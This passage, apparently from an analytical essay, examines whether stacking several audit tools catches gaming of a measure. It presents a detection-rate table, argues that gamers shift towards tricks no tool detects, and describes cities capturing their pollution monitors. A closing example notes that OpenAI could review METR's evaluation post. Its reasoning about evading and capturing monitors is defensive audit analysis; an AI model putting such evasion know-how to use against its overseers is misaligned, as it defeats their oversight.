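The third premise holds for many kinds of gaming. If a planner reports some of its failures in order to pass the excess significance test, it also exaggerates less, and a comparison with the registry would still reveal the failures it hid. Coaching is an exception because it gets past nearly every detection tool without further effort.

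The weakest premise is that the tools fail independently. Tools that use different evidence may do so for some kinds of gaming, but they all fail together when the measure itself is corrupt. In the table, each tool detects 40% of gaming on its own. The rows differ in the share of gaming that no tool can detect, and the tools fail independently on the rest.

| Gaming that no tool can detect | Detected by one tool | Detected by three tools | Detected by five tools |
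|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 78% | 92% |
| 20% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| 40% | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An auditor who knew only that each tool detects 40% of gaming couldn't tell which row applied. Even if only 20% of gaming is undetectable at first, that share will grow, because a planner that knows the tools will shift towards gaming they can't detect. So will a population of planners that the city selects for passing the audit.

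The conclusion therefore has to be weaker. Adding a tool never makes the full set easier to satisfy, provided that the auditor doesn't relax the other tools to make room for it. How much harder the set becomes to satisfy depends on what the new tool can detect that the others can't. If an auditor already runs three tests on the reported t-statistics, a fourth would probably add less than a few interviews about how residents spent the previous day.

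Zou's data contain a small example of a useful second check. Sites that measured every sixth day showed no sign of gaming if they also had a monitor that ran every day. The daily monitor would probably have been enough by itself, but it did remove the benefit of cleaning up only on the days the other one ran.

Tools that start out independent may not stay independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies Chinese cities whose pollution monitors are run by outside firms. The cities' characteristics didn't predict which firm they got, so the arrangement began much like the random assignment in Gujarat. But some cities then signed other contracts with the firm that ran their monitors, and air pollution dropped noticeably around that time. The paper's title implies that these cities had captured their monitors.

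A planner can also influence every tool at once if it controls what the auditor may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A city's auditor should settle its right to publish before it sees any results.
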